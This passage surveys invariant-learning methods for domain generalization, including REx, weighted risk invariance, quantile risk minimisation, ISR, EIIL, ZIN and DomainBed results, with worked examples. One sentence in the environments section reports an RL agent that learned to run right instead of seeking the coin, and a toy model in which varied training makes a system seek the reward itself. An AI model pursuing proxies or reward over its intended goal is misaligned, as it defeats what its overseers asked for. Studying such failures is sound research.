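| s₁ only | a mixture of both |
| s_Y and s₂ | none |

For the third row, the formula shows that when a₁ + a₂ = 1, the risk is lowest at a₂ = s_Y²/(s_Y² + s₂²). This is strictly between 0 and 1, so the best predictor uses both variables. Eastwood and colleagues instead state that the best choice is X₁ alone if s_Y is smaller than s₂ and X₂ alone if it is larger. With s_Y² = 10 and s₂² = 1, the best coefficients are a₁ = 0.091 and a₂ = 0.909, which invariant causal prediction also accepted in the earlier variation on this example.

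In Arjovsky and colleagues' original Example 1, s₁² and s_Y² both rise from 10 to 20, so the second row applies. Equalizing the risks gives the predictor X₂, which has an error of 1 in both environments. A strong REx penalty therefore raises the coefficient on X₂ from ERM's 0.9375 to 1, moving the predictor even further from the cause.

The same thing happened when Krueger and colleagues ran REx on Arjovsky and colleagues' synthetic regressions with ten causes and ten effects. REx was about as accurate as IRM when the noise in the effects varied across environments. When the noise in the target, Y, varied, REx's squared error on the effects' coefficients was 19.15 in one set-up, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Krueger and colleagues tried to allow for the different noise levels by subtracting the variance of Y in each environment from that environment's risk, but this did not solve the problem,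 and it spoiled the results on tasks where REx had worked. IRM avoids the failure because it requires only the average of Y given the features to be stable.

Eastwood and colleagues point out that the effect can still be the better predictor when the goal is stable performance rather than causal knowledge. If the noise in Y can grow without limit but the equation for X₂ never changes, "predict X₁" has unbounded risk, while "predict X₂" always has an error of s₂². If interventions can change X₂'s equation, the ranking reverses. We can't tell from equal training risks which of these perturbation sets is right.

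### When some inputs are harder than others

Risks can also differ across environments when P(Y|Φ) is the same in all of them. The earlier classifier, which misclassifies 2% of adult animals and 30% of cubs, has an error rate of 4.8% in an environment where 10% of the animals are cubs and 16% in one where half are. The relationship between an animal's appearance and its species is the same in both environments, but V-REx would penalise the classifier for the difference in error rates.

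In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong and colleagues call a change in the distribution of the stable features "invariant covariate shift". Under this shift, the invariant predictor's risk stays equal across environments if every input is equally hard to predict, but differs if some inputs are harder than others.

To show this, they made two versions of Colored MNIST. In the first, the label noise depends on the digit. In the second, the mix of digits also differs between environments. They calculated the V-REx penalty for a predictor that uses only the digit and one that uses only the colour. In the first version, the penalty was 0 for the digit and 0.0054 for the colour. In the second, it was 0.0011 for the digit and 0.0004 for the colour, so the penalty favoured colour, the spurious feature. More data cannot correct this, because the true risks differ between environments.

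Their remedy is to weight the examples before comparing the risks. To compare environments i and j, each example from i gets a weight equal to the density of its stable features in j, and vice versa. In the animal example, the weighted risks are

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.024

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.024

Each kind of animal now counts equally in both sums, so any predictor that uses only the stable features passes. Wong and colleagues also prove that in linear regression, if the environments vary enough, every predictor that passes ignores the spurious features.

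| Method | Digit-dependent noise | Also different digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

Computing the weights requires the density of the stable features, which isn't known in advance. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating the densities and training the predictor, but this isn't guaranteed to converge. They also chose the settings for all the methods using data from the test environment. IRM's drop in the second column has a different cause from V-REx's. In theory, the shift doesn't lead IRM to the wrong predictor, but it increases the amount of data IRM needs.

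### Aligning gradients instead of risks

Koyama and Yamaguchi derived a related method, inter-environment gradient alignment, from their work on the maximal invariant predictor. V-REx penalises differences between the risks, whereas this method penalises differences between their gradients. Let g_e be the gradient of the risk in environment e with respect to the model's parameters θ, and let ḡ be the average of these gradients. The method minimises

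average over e of R_e(θ − s·ḡ) + λ · (variance of g_e across environments)

The variance is summed over all parameters. The first term is the average risk after one gradient step of size s. If the gradients agree, a step that helps in one environment also helps in the others.

Like MM-REx, the method covers some environments that are not mixtures of the training environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi show that, for a suitable λ, the objective is approximately an upper bound on the risk over all combinations of the training environments with weights above some negative limit. Allowing more negative weights requires a larger λ.

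The paper's linear example shows that the gradient step is essential. In it, Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is ε·Y plus noise, where ε varies between environments. At the correct predictor, X₁, the slope of the risk with respect to the coefficient of X₂ is −2ε, so the gradients differ between environments. They agree only at the predictor 2·X₁. A step of size 0.5 from there leads to X₁, but a step of size 0.1 leads to 1.8·X₁. The method therefore finds the right predictor in this example only if the learner also chooses the step size s to minimise the risk.

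In Koyama and Yamaguchi's own tests on Colored MNIST, gradient alignment reached 62.0% accuracy in the worst environment, and IRM reached 59.2%. They also built a harder version by adding a blue channel, which is on in a different share of images in each environment. The label disagrees with the shape in 25% of images when the channel is off and in 75% when it is on, so shape is equipredictive when combined with the blue channel but not alone. On this task, gradient alignment scored 59.4%, IRM 43.0% and ERM 17.6%. The best possible score was 75%.

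The method has so far been hard to apply to larger problems. As with IRMv1, sampling error in small minibatches inflates the penalty. Koyama and Yamaguchi computed each gradient on the full dataset. They could not train a good invariant predictor with smaller batches, so they could not use the method on standard image datasets such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Minimising a quantile of the risk

The worst case can be too pessimistic, and the average hides bad environments. Eastwood and colleagues propose an intermediate aim, quantile risk minimisation. They assume that training and test environments are random draws from the same population, such as a random sample of 100 hospitals from all those in the United States. A predictor then has a distribution of risks over environments, and the method minimises the α-quantile of that distribution:

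minimise t over f and t, subject to: R_e(f) ≤ t with probability at least α

With α = 0.9, the goal is to find a predictor whose risk is at most t in 90% of hospitals, with t as small as possible. Setting α = 1 minimizes the worst-case risk, ignoring environments with probability zero.

The learner has to estimate the quantile from the training risks alone. One option is to fit a normal distribution to them, which gives the objective

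μ + z_α · σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training risks, and z_α is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.28 for α = 0.9). Another option is to place a small bell curve on each training risk and add the curves up. Both estimates allow for risks higher than any in training, so this method also extrapolates.

Dividing the V-REx objective by the number of environments m gives μ + (γ/m)·σ². For a given predictor, the two objectives are equal if γ = m·z_α/σ. Because σ differs between predictors, a fixed α does not correspond to a fixed γ. The two methods agree in the limit. As α approaches 1, z_α grows without bound, and the chosen predictor's risks converge to equality, at a level no higher than the risk of any equal-risk predictor in the class. To prove this for the normal version, let f₀ be a predictor with equal risks and mean risk μ₀. Its objective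 is μ₀ for every α, and the chosen predictor's objective cannot be higher. If risks cannot be negative, the chosen predictor's σ is therefore at most μ₀/z_α, which shrinks to zero.

Eastwood and colleagues also weaken the conditions for recovering the causes in the linear case. They drop the requirement of three interventions per variable and instead require that no other linear predictor has risks that are equal across environments and as low as the causal predictor's. They must still assume that the causal predictor's own risk is the same in every environment, so their method, like REx, fails when the noise in Y changes between environments.

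With few environments, α is no longer a believable probability. For two environments, σ is |R₁ − R₂|/√2, so the normal version is the same as MM-REx for a suitable λ_min. In the two-bit model, this version selects exactly the shape predictor only when 1 − α is below about 4 in 10 million. For Colored MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues tried values of 1 − α from e⁻¹⁰⁰ down to e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. They compared networks trained from random weights with networks first trained by ordinary ERM.

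| Method | Random start | Start from ERM |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Group DRO | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 50.7% | 57.7% |
| IRM | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| Quantile risk minimisation | 53.4% | 71.4% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 71.6% |

An ERM network trained on greyscale images scored 72.1%. The starting point made far more difference than the choice between the last three methods.

A dataset with many environments is a better test of the quantile idea. iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap pictures, has 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. With α = 0.9, the method lowered the 90% quantile of the test risk from ERM's 2.73 to 1.81. With α = 0.99, it lowered the risk at the worst camera from 5.25 to 3.55. The average risk also fell, from 1.31 to about 1, which the theory does not guarantee. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be harder than a random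 sample.

On a dataset of molecules with more than 40,000 test environments, setting α to 0.99 cut the worst risk from 16.04 to 7.16 and left the average almost unchanged. The environments contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst risk may reflect a handful of molecules. The published comparison with IRM and group DRO on this dataset is unusable because the quantiles listed for both methods are identical to the ones listed for iWildCam.

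## How many environments are needed and what must vary between them

Invariant causal prediction, IRM and risk extrapolation all compare training environments, so they cannot reject a correlation that is the same in every one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. The program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. More levels with the coin at the right end would not have helped. More varied training can favour a strategy that works in every environment. For example, in the toy model of *Physics of RL*, it makes a system more likely to seek the reward itself.

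The number of environments therefore matters less than what differs between them. Suppose that green ground means "cow" with probability 0.85 in nine countries. A tenth country with the same probability gives no evidence against green ground, even if its cows, light and cameras are very different, but a country where the probability is 0.6 rules it out. Liu and colleagues state this as a theorem: if the label depends on the learner's best representation in the same way in a new environment as in the old ones, the set of equipredictive representations stays the same. The theorem is slightly too strong, because in the earlier example of coughing patients, a clinic with a different mix of ages can rule out cough alone even though age and cough together predict illness as they do elsewhere. The pair remains equipredictive, though, and was already the better representation.

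### Counting environments for a linear model

Arjovsky and colleagues give a sufficient number of environments for linear data. In their Theorem 9, the target is

Y = γᵀZ₁ + ε

where Z₁ is a list of stable variables and ε is noise that is independent of them and has mean zero. The learner doesn't see Z₁. It sees d inputs X, which are linear mixtures of Z₁ and other variables Z₂. These other variables can be correlated with Z₁ and with the noise in any way, and the correlations can change between environments. Some linear function of X recovers Z₁, so there is a list of coefficients v\* for which v\*ᵀX = γᵀZ₁.

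Let Φ be a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the d inputs. By the theorem, if about d − r + d/r training environments are in "linear general position", then a predictor built on Φ that is optimal in all of them is also optimal on Φ in every environment.

The reason is a count of dimensions. Let v be the coefficients of the learned predictor and let u = v − v\*, so that its error is uᵀX − ε. The predictor can be optimal in environment e only if this error is uncorrelated with every feature in Φ:

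Φq_e = 0, where q_e = E_e[X(uᵀX − ε)]

All the q_e must lie in the null space of Φ, which has d − r dimensions. General position means that the q_e span more than d − r dimensions whenever u is nonzero, so u must be zero and v must equal v\*.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that environments with randomly chosen covariances are in general position with probability one. Real environments can easily fail to meet this condition. For example, two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they count as a single environment.

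The theorem requires many more environments than the experiments used. In the synthetic regressions with ten causes and ten effects, d is 20 and the ideal Φ has rank 10, so the theorem requires about 12 environments, but the experiments used three. For 14-by-14 images with two colour channels, d is 392, and a Φ of rank 10 would need about 420. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments are often enough. They attribute this to some problems having only one representation, the causal one, that can give the same E[Y|Φ] in two different environments, but they leave open which problems these are.

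### Environments that vary smoothly

Kamath and colleagues identify one such class of problems. They describe the perturbation set using a parameter θ, such as the flip rate β in the two-bit model, and ask when a representation that passes at a few values of θ must pass at all of them.

It is not enough that the probabilities change continuously with θ, as the counterexample mentioned in an earlier section shows. As θ rises from 0 to 1/4, the flip rate of colour rises from 0 to 0.3, while that of shape stays at 0.1. Above 1/4, the flip rate of colour stays at 0.3 and that of shape rises from 0.1 towards 1. A learner with data from every environment below 1/4 would have no evidence of this change, so it would conclude that shape is stable and predict 0.8·X₁, with a loss of 0.18. As θ approaches 1, the loss of that predictor approaches 1.62, while predicting 0 for every image has a loss of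 0.5.

The family has a kink at 1/4. The positive result rules out such kinks by requiring each probability to be an analytic function of θ, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero, such as isolated points on a line.

If the inputs and labels can take only finitely many values, almost any two environments in an analytic family reveal exactly which representations are equipredictive in the weaker, IRM sense. The proof looks at a group S of inputs that a representation might lump together. The average label in the group is a ratio n_S(θ)/d_S(θ) of two analytic functions. If this ratio is not constant, two environments θ₁ and θ₂ fail to show it only when

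n_S(θ₁) · d_S(θ₂) = n_S(θ₂) · d_S(θ₁)

The difference between the two sides of the equation is analytic and not always zero, so the equation holds for almost no pairs of environments. Since there are finitely many groups, almost no pair fails for any group. But if the flip rate of colour is θ(1 − θ), for example, the pair θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7 fails because colour has the same flip rate in both environments and so looks stable.

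This guarantee is weaker in practice because it assumes exact probabilities, so flip rates of 0.150 and 0.151 count as different. With real data, it would take about a million examples from each environment before that difference was twice its standard error. The result for two environments also applies only to the full IRM condition. For scalar IRM, the proof needs a whole range of training environments, and even then scalar IRM can choose a predictor that relies on colour, as an earlier section showed.

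When inputs can take infinitely many values, Kamath and colleagues again need a whole range of environments, and they don't know whether a finite number would be enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski construct an example in which two are not enough.

### Unstable features with a stable sum

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model in which the label y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment, and two kinds of features depend on it:

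z_c = y·μ_c + noise with variance σ_c²

z_e = y·μ_e + noise with variance σ_e²

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each feature. The invariant features z_c have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the d_e environmental features z_e change between environments. The learner sees a function of all these features that loses no information, and has unlimited data from each training environment.

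If that function is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features. The following example has one invariant feature, two environmental features A and B, and only two training environments. All noise variances are 1. The table shows each feature's average among examples with y = 1. The averages for y = −1 have the opposite sign.

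| Feature | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| A + B | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Neither A nor B has a stable relationship with the label, but the joint distribution of A + B and the label is identical in the two training environments. The sum therefore passes any test that compares those environments, including tests for equal risks and for equal distributions given the label. It is also a much stronger signal than the invariant feature. The error rates below assume that both labels are equally common.

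| Predictor uses | Error in either training environment | Error in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A + B | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Both | 1.0% | 93.2% |

IRM prefers the last predictor to the first, because both satisfy its constraint and the last has the lower training risk.

The general construction looks for a direction p, of length one, with

pᵀμ_e = c · σ_e² for every training environment e

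Here c is the same in every environment. The best coefficient for a Gaussian feature of this kind is twice its mean divided by its variance, which is 2c in every environment, so the feature pᵀz_e satisfies the IRM constraint. There is one equation for each environment and one unknown for each environmental feature. If the means are linearly independent, the equations have a solution with c ≠ 0 whenever there are at least as many features as environments. With one more environment than features, they generally have only the useless solution with c = 0. In the example, a third environment where A averages 0 and B averages 1 would be enough, because A + B would then average 1.

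Adding environments weakens the spurious signal only slowly until the last one removes it. If the means μ_e are orthogonal and equally long, the strength of the shared combination is proportional to one over the square root of the number of environments, so going from 4 environments to 16 only halves it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with balanced labels, a predictor that uses only environmental features beats the invariant one in training if the shared combination has a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than the best combination of invariant features. In the example, these ratios are 2.12 and 1.

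This count improves on Theorem 9 for classification. With ten invariant and ten environmental features, it requires 11 environments instead of about 12. The gap is larger for images, because the requirement in Theorem 9 grows with the number of pixels, while the new count depends only on the number of environmental features. Theorem 9 also doesn't cover the case of too few environments. However, a photograph may well have hundreds of environmental features, and few datasets have hundreds of environments that differ in all of them.

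### Invariant near the training data, and nowhere else

If the inputs are a non-linear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can look invariant in training and behave like ERM elsewhere. Suppose there are 1,000 environmental features with variance 1. A sample from a Gaussian in so many dimensions is nearly always about √1000, or 31.6, away from its mean. A ball of radius 38.7 around the mean therefore contains almost every sample. The construction draws such a ball for each label in each training environment and defines the predictor in two parts:

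- inside the balls, it uses only the invariant features, in the best possible way;
- outside them, it uses all the features, with the coefficients that ERM would choose.

By their bound, at most about 3 training examples in 100 trillion fall outside the balls. The IRM penalty depends on the square of that fraction, so it is practically zero. This predictor usually has lower risk on those few examples than the invariant predictor does, so the IRM objective can favour it unless λ is enormous. But if the means in a new environment are far enough from all the balls, nearly every new example falls outside, and the predictor relies on the environmental features just as ERM does. If those features' relationship with the label is also reversed strongly enough, the error rate is above about 97%.

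Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. This is narrower than their conclusion that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ERM in this setting. A training set of a million examples would almost certainly contain none outside the balls, so nothing in the data would favour this predictor over the invariant one. A real network's behaviour outside the balls depends on its architecture and training. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorise them. In Colored MNIST, every combination of shape and colour occurs in every environment, so there is no region outside the training data where a predictor could switch to colour.

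### Getting by with two environments

IRM needs so many environments in the linear Gaussian model partly because it uses only some of the information in them. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, propose two methods for the same model that look directly for the directions in which the data vary. The simpler one, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

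1. In each environment, average the inputs of all examples with the label 1.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ between environments, using principal component analysis. The invariant features have the same averages everywhere, so only environmental features can cause the differences.
3. Remove those directions from the inputs.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on what is left.

This method also requires more environments than environmental features. In the example with A and B, the averages in the two training environments differ only in the direction A − B. The method removes that direction and keeps A + B, so it fails in the same way as IRM. Its advantage over IRM is that it has no local minima where training could get stuck.

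ISR-Cov, the other method, compares variances and covariances instead of averages. Suppose the variance of A and B is 1 in one training environment and 4 in the other. Subtracting one covariance matrix from the other leaves 3 for A, 3 for B and 0 for the invariant feature, so the method keeps only the invariant feature. Two environments are therefore enough, no matter how many environmental features there are. IRM can still fail on the same data, because the combination 7B − 2A has the same ratio of mean to variance in both environments (3/53 and 12/212), and therefore the same best coefficient.

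ISR-Cov does not need many environments, but they must vary in a particular way. In the model, all the environmental features share one variance, so they change together. If only the variance of A changed, the method would keep B. ISR-Cov also assumes that the invariant features have a fixed distribution given the label, which is a different condition from equipredictiveness, and it must be given the number of invariant features.

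Wang and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic data with five invariant and five environmental features. ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor once there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov did so with two, provided the variances differed. IRM needed more environments than either. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) later extended ISR-Mean to several classes. Each class supplies its own set of averages, so the number of environments needed falls to about d_e/k + 1 for k classes. With d_e = 100 environmental features and k = 10 classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101.

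These methods need environment labels only to estimate averages and covariances, so labeling a sample of the data can be enough. On Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues applied ISR-Mean to the features of a network trained by ERM, using the background as the environment. With background labels for 10% of the training pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.4%.

### Inferring the environments

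Many datasets come with no environment labels at all. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to reconstruct useful environments from the mistakes of an ordinary model. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, for example by ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed, and divide the examples into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
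3. Train a new model on these environments with an invariance method such as IRM.

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, suppose the reference model is 0.7·X₂, the best predictor from colour alone in the pooled data. The derivative in the penalty is −0.21 for every example whose colour agrees with its label and 1.19 for every other example, so the penalty is largest when these two groups are in separate environments. Colour is then always right in one environment and always wrong in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. The contrast is far clearer than in the original environments, where colour is right 90% and 80% of the time. Creager and colleagues found that IRM did better with the inferred environments than with the original ones.

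The method depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues prove that the split is the best possible if the model uses only that feature, but they have no such guarantee if it uses a mixture of features. If the model used only shape, the same procedure would separate the examples by whether shape predicts the label correctly, and the new model would learn to ignore shape.

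Heterogeneous risk minimisation, by Liu and colleagues, infers the environments repeatedly instead of relying on one reference model. It alternates between two modules. The first sorts the examples into clusters, each with its own relationship between the target and the features that currently seem unstable, which at the start are all the features. The second treats the clusters as environments and uses a version of Koyama and Yamaguchi's gradient penalty to select features whose relationship to the target is stable across them. The first module then clusters the examples again using the rejected features, which can produce a sharper division.

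Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated regression where 95% of the training data came from one environment and 5% from another, in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Their method's highest error in any test environment was 0.465, compared with 0.577 after a single round, 0.613 for EIIL and 0.608 for ERM. IRM reached 0.472 with the true environment labels. Liu and colleagues also prove that each module has an optimal solution when the other is already optimal, but this does not establish whether the loop reaches those solutions from its starting point.

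Inference could also improve environment labels that are too coarse. In Liu and colleagues' earlier example with cats and dogs, the background looks equally reliable in both training environments. But each environment mixes two sources, one where the background always predicts the animal correctly and one where it always predicts the wrong animal. Separating the sources would show that the background is unreliable.

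### Why pooled data are not enough

An algorithm that can divide the data freely can make almost any feature look unstable, so something has to determine which divisions count. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that the pooled data cannot do this. Their example is a pool in which shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, colour agrees 85% of the time, and the two kinds of errors are independent. Two different processes produce exactly this pool:

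- shape agrees 75% of the time in both environments, and colour 80% in one and 90% in the other;
- colour agrees 85% of the time in both environments, and shape 80% in one and 70% in the other.

Shape is stable in the first process, Colored MNIST, but spurious in the second, where colour is stable. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data gets the same input in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Lin and colleagues built the second dataset from MNIST as well, with a test environment where shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

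| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that ERM mostly learns the spurious feature. This is true on the first dataset, where the spurious feature is colour, so EIIL matches IRM. On the second dataset, ERM also mostly learns colour, but colour is now the stable feature, so EIIL discards the feature it should keep.

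The example generalises. Lin and colleagues, who define invariant features as the direct causes of the label, prove that for any pooled distribution with invariant and spurious features, another process produces the same distribution with a different set of invariant features. Methods without environment labels therefore require some further assumption to work. EIIL relies on the assumption about ERM, and heterogeneous risk minimisation relies on spurious relationships differing more between clusters than stable ones do.

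### What extra information has to provide

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, makes the extra information explicit. Each example comes with additional variables Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function ρ(Z) divides the examples into a chosen number of environments, usually two. For a given representation Φ and classifier w, the penalty is

max over ρ of Σ_k [ R_k(w∘Φ) − min over w_k of R_k(w_k∘Φ) ]

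where R_k is the loss on the examples in inferred environment k. The penalty measures how much the loss would fall if each environment could have its own classifier. The learner chooses Φ and w to minimise the total loss plus a multiple of this penalty, while ρ tries to find the division that makes the penalty largest. Unlike EIIL, ρ can't assign each example individually. It has to give examples with the same Z the same assignment.

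Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that the method selects exactly the invariant features if Z meets two conditions, and that it fails if either is violated:

- once the invariant features are known, no division based on Z gives further information about the label;
- for every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its relationship to the label.

In Colored MNIST, a record of each image's environment meets both conditions. The label violates the first, because dividing the images by label makes even shape look unstable. An example's index in the dataset also violates it, since a flexible enough ρ could use the indices to group the examples by label. The second condition restates the principle from the start of this section that the method keeps a feature if no division changes that feature's relationship to the label.

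In one simulation, a stable feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while a spurious one agreed 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With time as Z, ZIN reached an accuracy of 85.4% in the worst test environment. IRM, which was given the true division into halves, reached 85.5%. ERM reached 57.3%, EIIL 16.8%, and heterogeneous risk minimisation 50.0%, no better than guessing.

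The quality of Z matters as much on real data. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, where smiling was correlated with gender in the training set. ZIN received annotations such as "young" or "eyeglasses", but not the gender labels. With one annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

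The first condition refers to the invariant features, which the learner doesn't yet know, so checking it requires some causal knowledge. Lin and colleagues advise against using any Z that is a direct cause or effect of the label. In a task of identifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the test environment, ZIN was 66.1% accurate with location as Z and 62.5% with climate as Z. They attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover.

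## Results on image and text tasks

For many of the accuracies in earlier sections, researchers used the test environment to choose settings such as the weight of a penalty. But someone who builds a classifier for a new hospital has no data from that hospital to tune it on. To compare methods fairly, researchers therefore have to choose every method's settings using only the training environments, and tune ERM as carefully as the other methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the paper that introduced IRM, ran a large comparison of this kind for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

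### DomainBed

The DomainBed test suite has seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST contain altered digits, and each environment in Rotated MNIST has digits rotated by a different angle. Terra Incognita contains Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, with each location as an environment. The other four (VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet) contain images of objects and animals from different collections or in different styles. The environments of PACS, for example, are art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches.

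For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and averaged the accuracy over the held-out environments. Every algorithm got the same network, the same data augmentation and 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations:

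- **Training validation** sets aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
- **Leave-one-out validation** trains without one of the training environments, measures accuracy there, and repeats this for each of them. The settings with the best average win, and the final model trains on all the training environments. This assumes that all environments come from the same population.
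- **Test validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark. They include it for comparison, with no more than 20 looks at the test data per algorithm.

The first release did not include V-REx, but its developers later ran it on the four datasets that required the least compute. The table gives accuracy in percent with training validation.

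| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | not run |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | not run |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | not run |

On most datasets, the methods differ by about as much as repeated runs of the same method do. The exception is DomainNet, where IRM scores 5.5 points below ERM. None of the eight alternatives beat ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than one point, regardless of how the settings were chosen.

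ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They suspect that this is due to a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more data. Such choices can affect accuracy much more than the training objective does. For example, an earlier publication reported 71.1% for risk extrapolation on PACS, while V-REx reached 85.8% in DomainBed.

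### Why Colored MNIST looks so different here

In their original papers, IRM and V-REx reached 66.9% and 68.7% on Colored MNIST, far above the 52% in DomainBed. DomainBed's figure is lower partly because it averages three tests, each using a different environment as the test environment. The table lists the three results separately.

| Test environment | Colour agrees with label in the two training environments | ERM | IRM | ERM, test validation | IRM, test validation |
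|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 80% and 10% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| β = 0.2 | 90% and 10% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| β = 0.9 | 90% and 80% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

In the first two rows, the relationship between colour and label differs so much across the training environments that colour is almost useless for predicting the label in the pooled data. ERM therefore learns shape on its own. Only the last row is the original task, where both methods score the same as a rule that uses only colour.

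The other reason is how settings were chosen. On validation images from the training environments in the last row, a colour rule is right 85% of the time and a shape rule 75%, so training validation favours colour. IRM's search had produced much better networks than the ones selected by training validation. When test validation was used to select from the same 20 candidates, the selected networks averaged 65.2% accuracy for IRM and 30.0% for ERM.

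Leave-one-out validation does not solve the problem. When β = 0.9 is the test environment, it still favours models that use colour, because colour works in both training environments. In the other two tests, it lowered ERM's accuracy from about 73% to 46%, probably because leaving out one of the two training environments leaves only one to train on. The network learns to use colour there and then fails in the left-out environment, where colour is reversed. Settings under which the network learns almost nothing can then get the best score. IRM also cannot compare environments when it trains on only one.

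IRM can therefore learn to use shape, but checking accuracy in the training environments doesn't reveal which network does so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Such a rule, like the method itself, needs an assumption about how the test environment differs from the training environments.

With test validation, IRM averaged 69.2% over all seven datasets and ERM averaged 68.9%. IRM led only because of Colored MNIST; over the other six datasets, it averaged 69.0% and ERM averaged 70.7%.

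### Do the benchmarks contain spurious correlations?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, a change of environment alters the images but probably not the relationship between image and label. This is covariate shift, and it leaves IRM no varying relationship to remove. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, DomainBed does not target spurious correlations. The separate Waterbirds dataset does, but it has no new environment at test time. Colored MNIST has both a spurious correlation and a new test environment, but its images are much simpler than real photographs.

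On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in a new environment, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious correlations, and shows that the pattern should not appear when those conditions hold. A benchmark with this pattern is therefore a poor test of methods that remove such correlations.

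In Colored MNIST, for example, the shape rule is more accurate than the colour rule only if colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time in the test environment. If colour agreed with the label 80% of the time, the colour rule would be more accurate there too, and a model that relied on colour would score higher. A feature can therefore be unstable without lowering the benchmark score of a model that uses it.

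*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes an audit of datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. Many of the image datasets showed accuracy on the line. The article contrasts them with the case of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of patients with the condition showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube misses the patients who still need one. A later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests building new benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

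Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging over test examples can hide the same problem. Suppose the background helps in 90% of test pictures and misleads in 10%. A model that uses the background might get 90% of the first group and 40% of the second right, for an overall accuracy of 85%. A model that ignores it and gets 80% right in both groups looks worse, although it makes a third as many errors on the misleading pictures.

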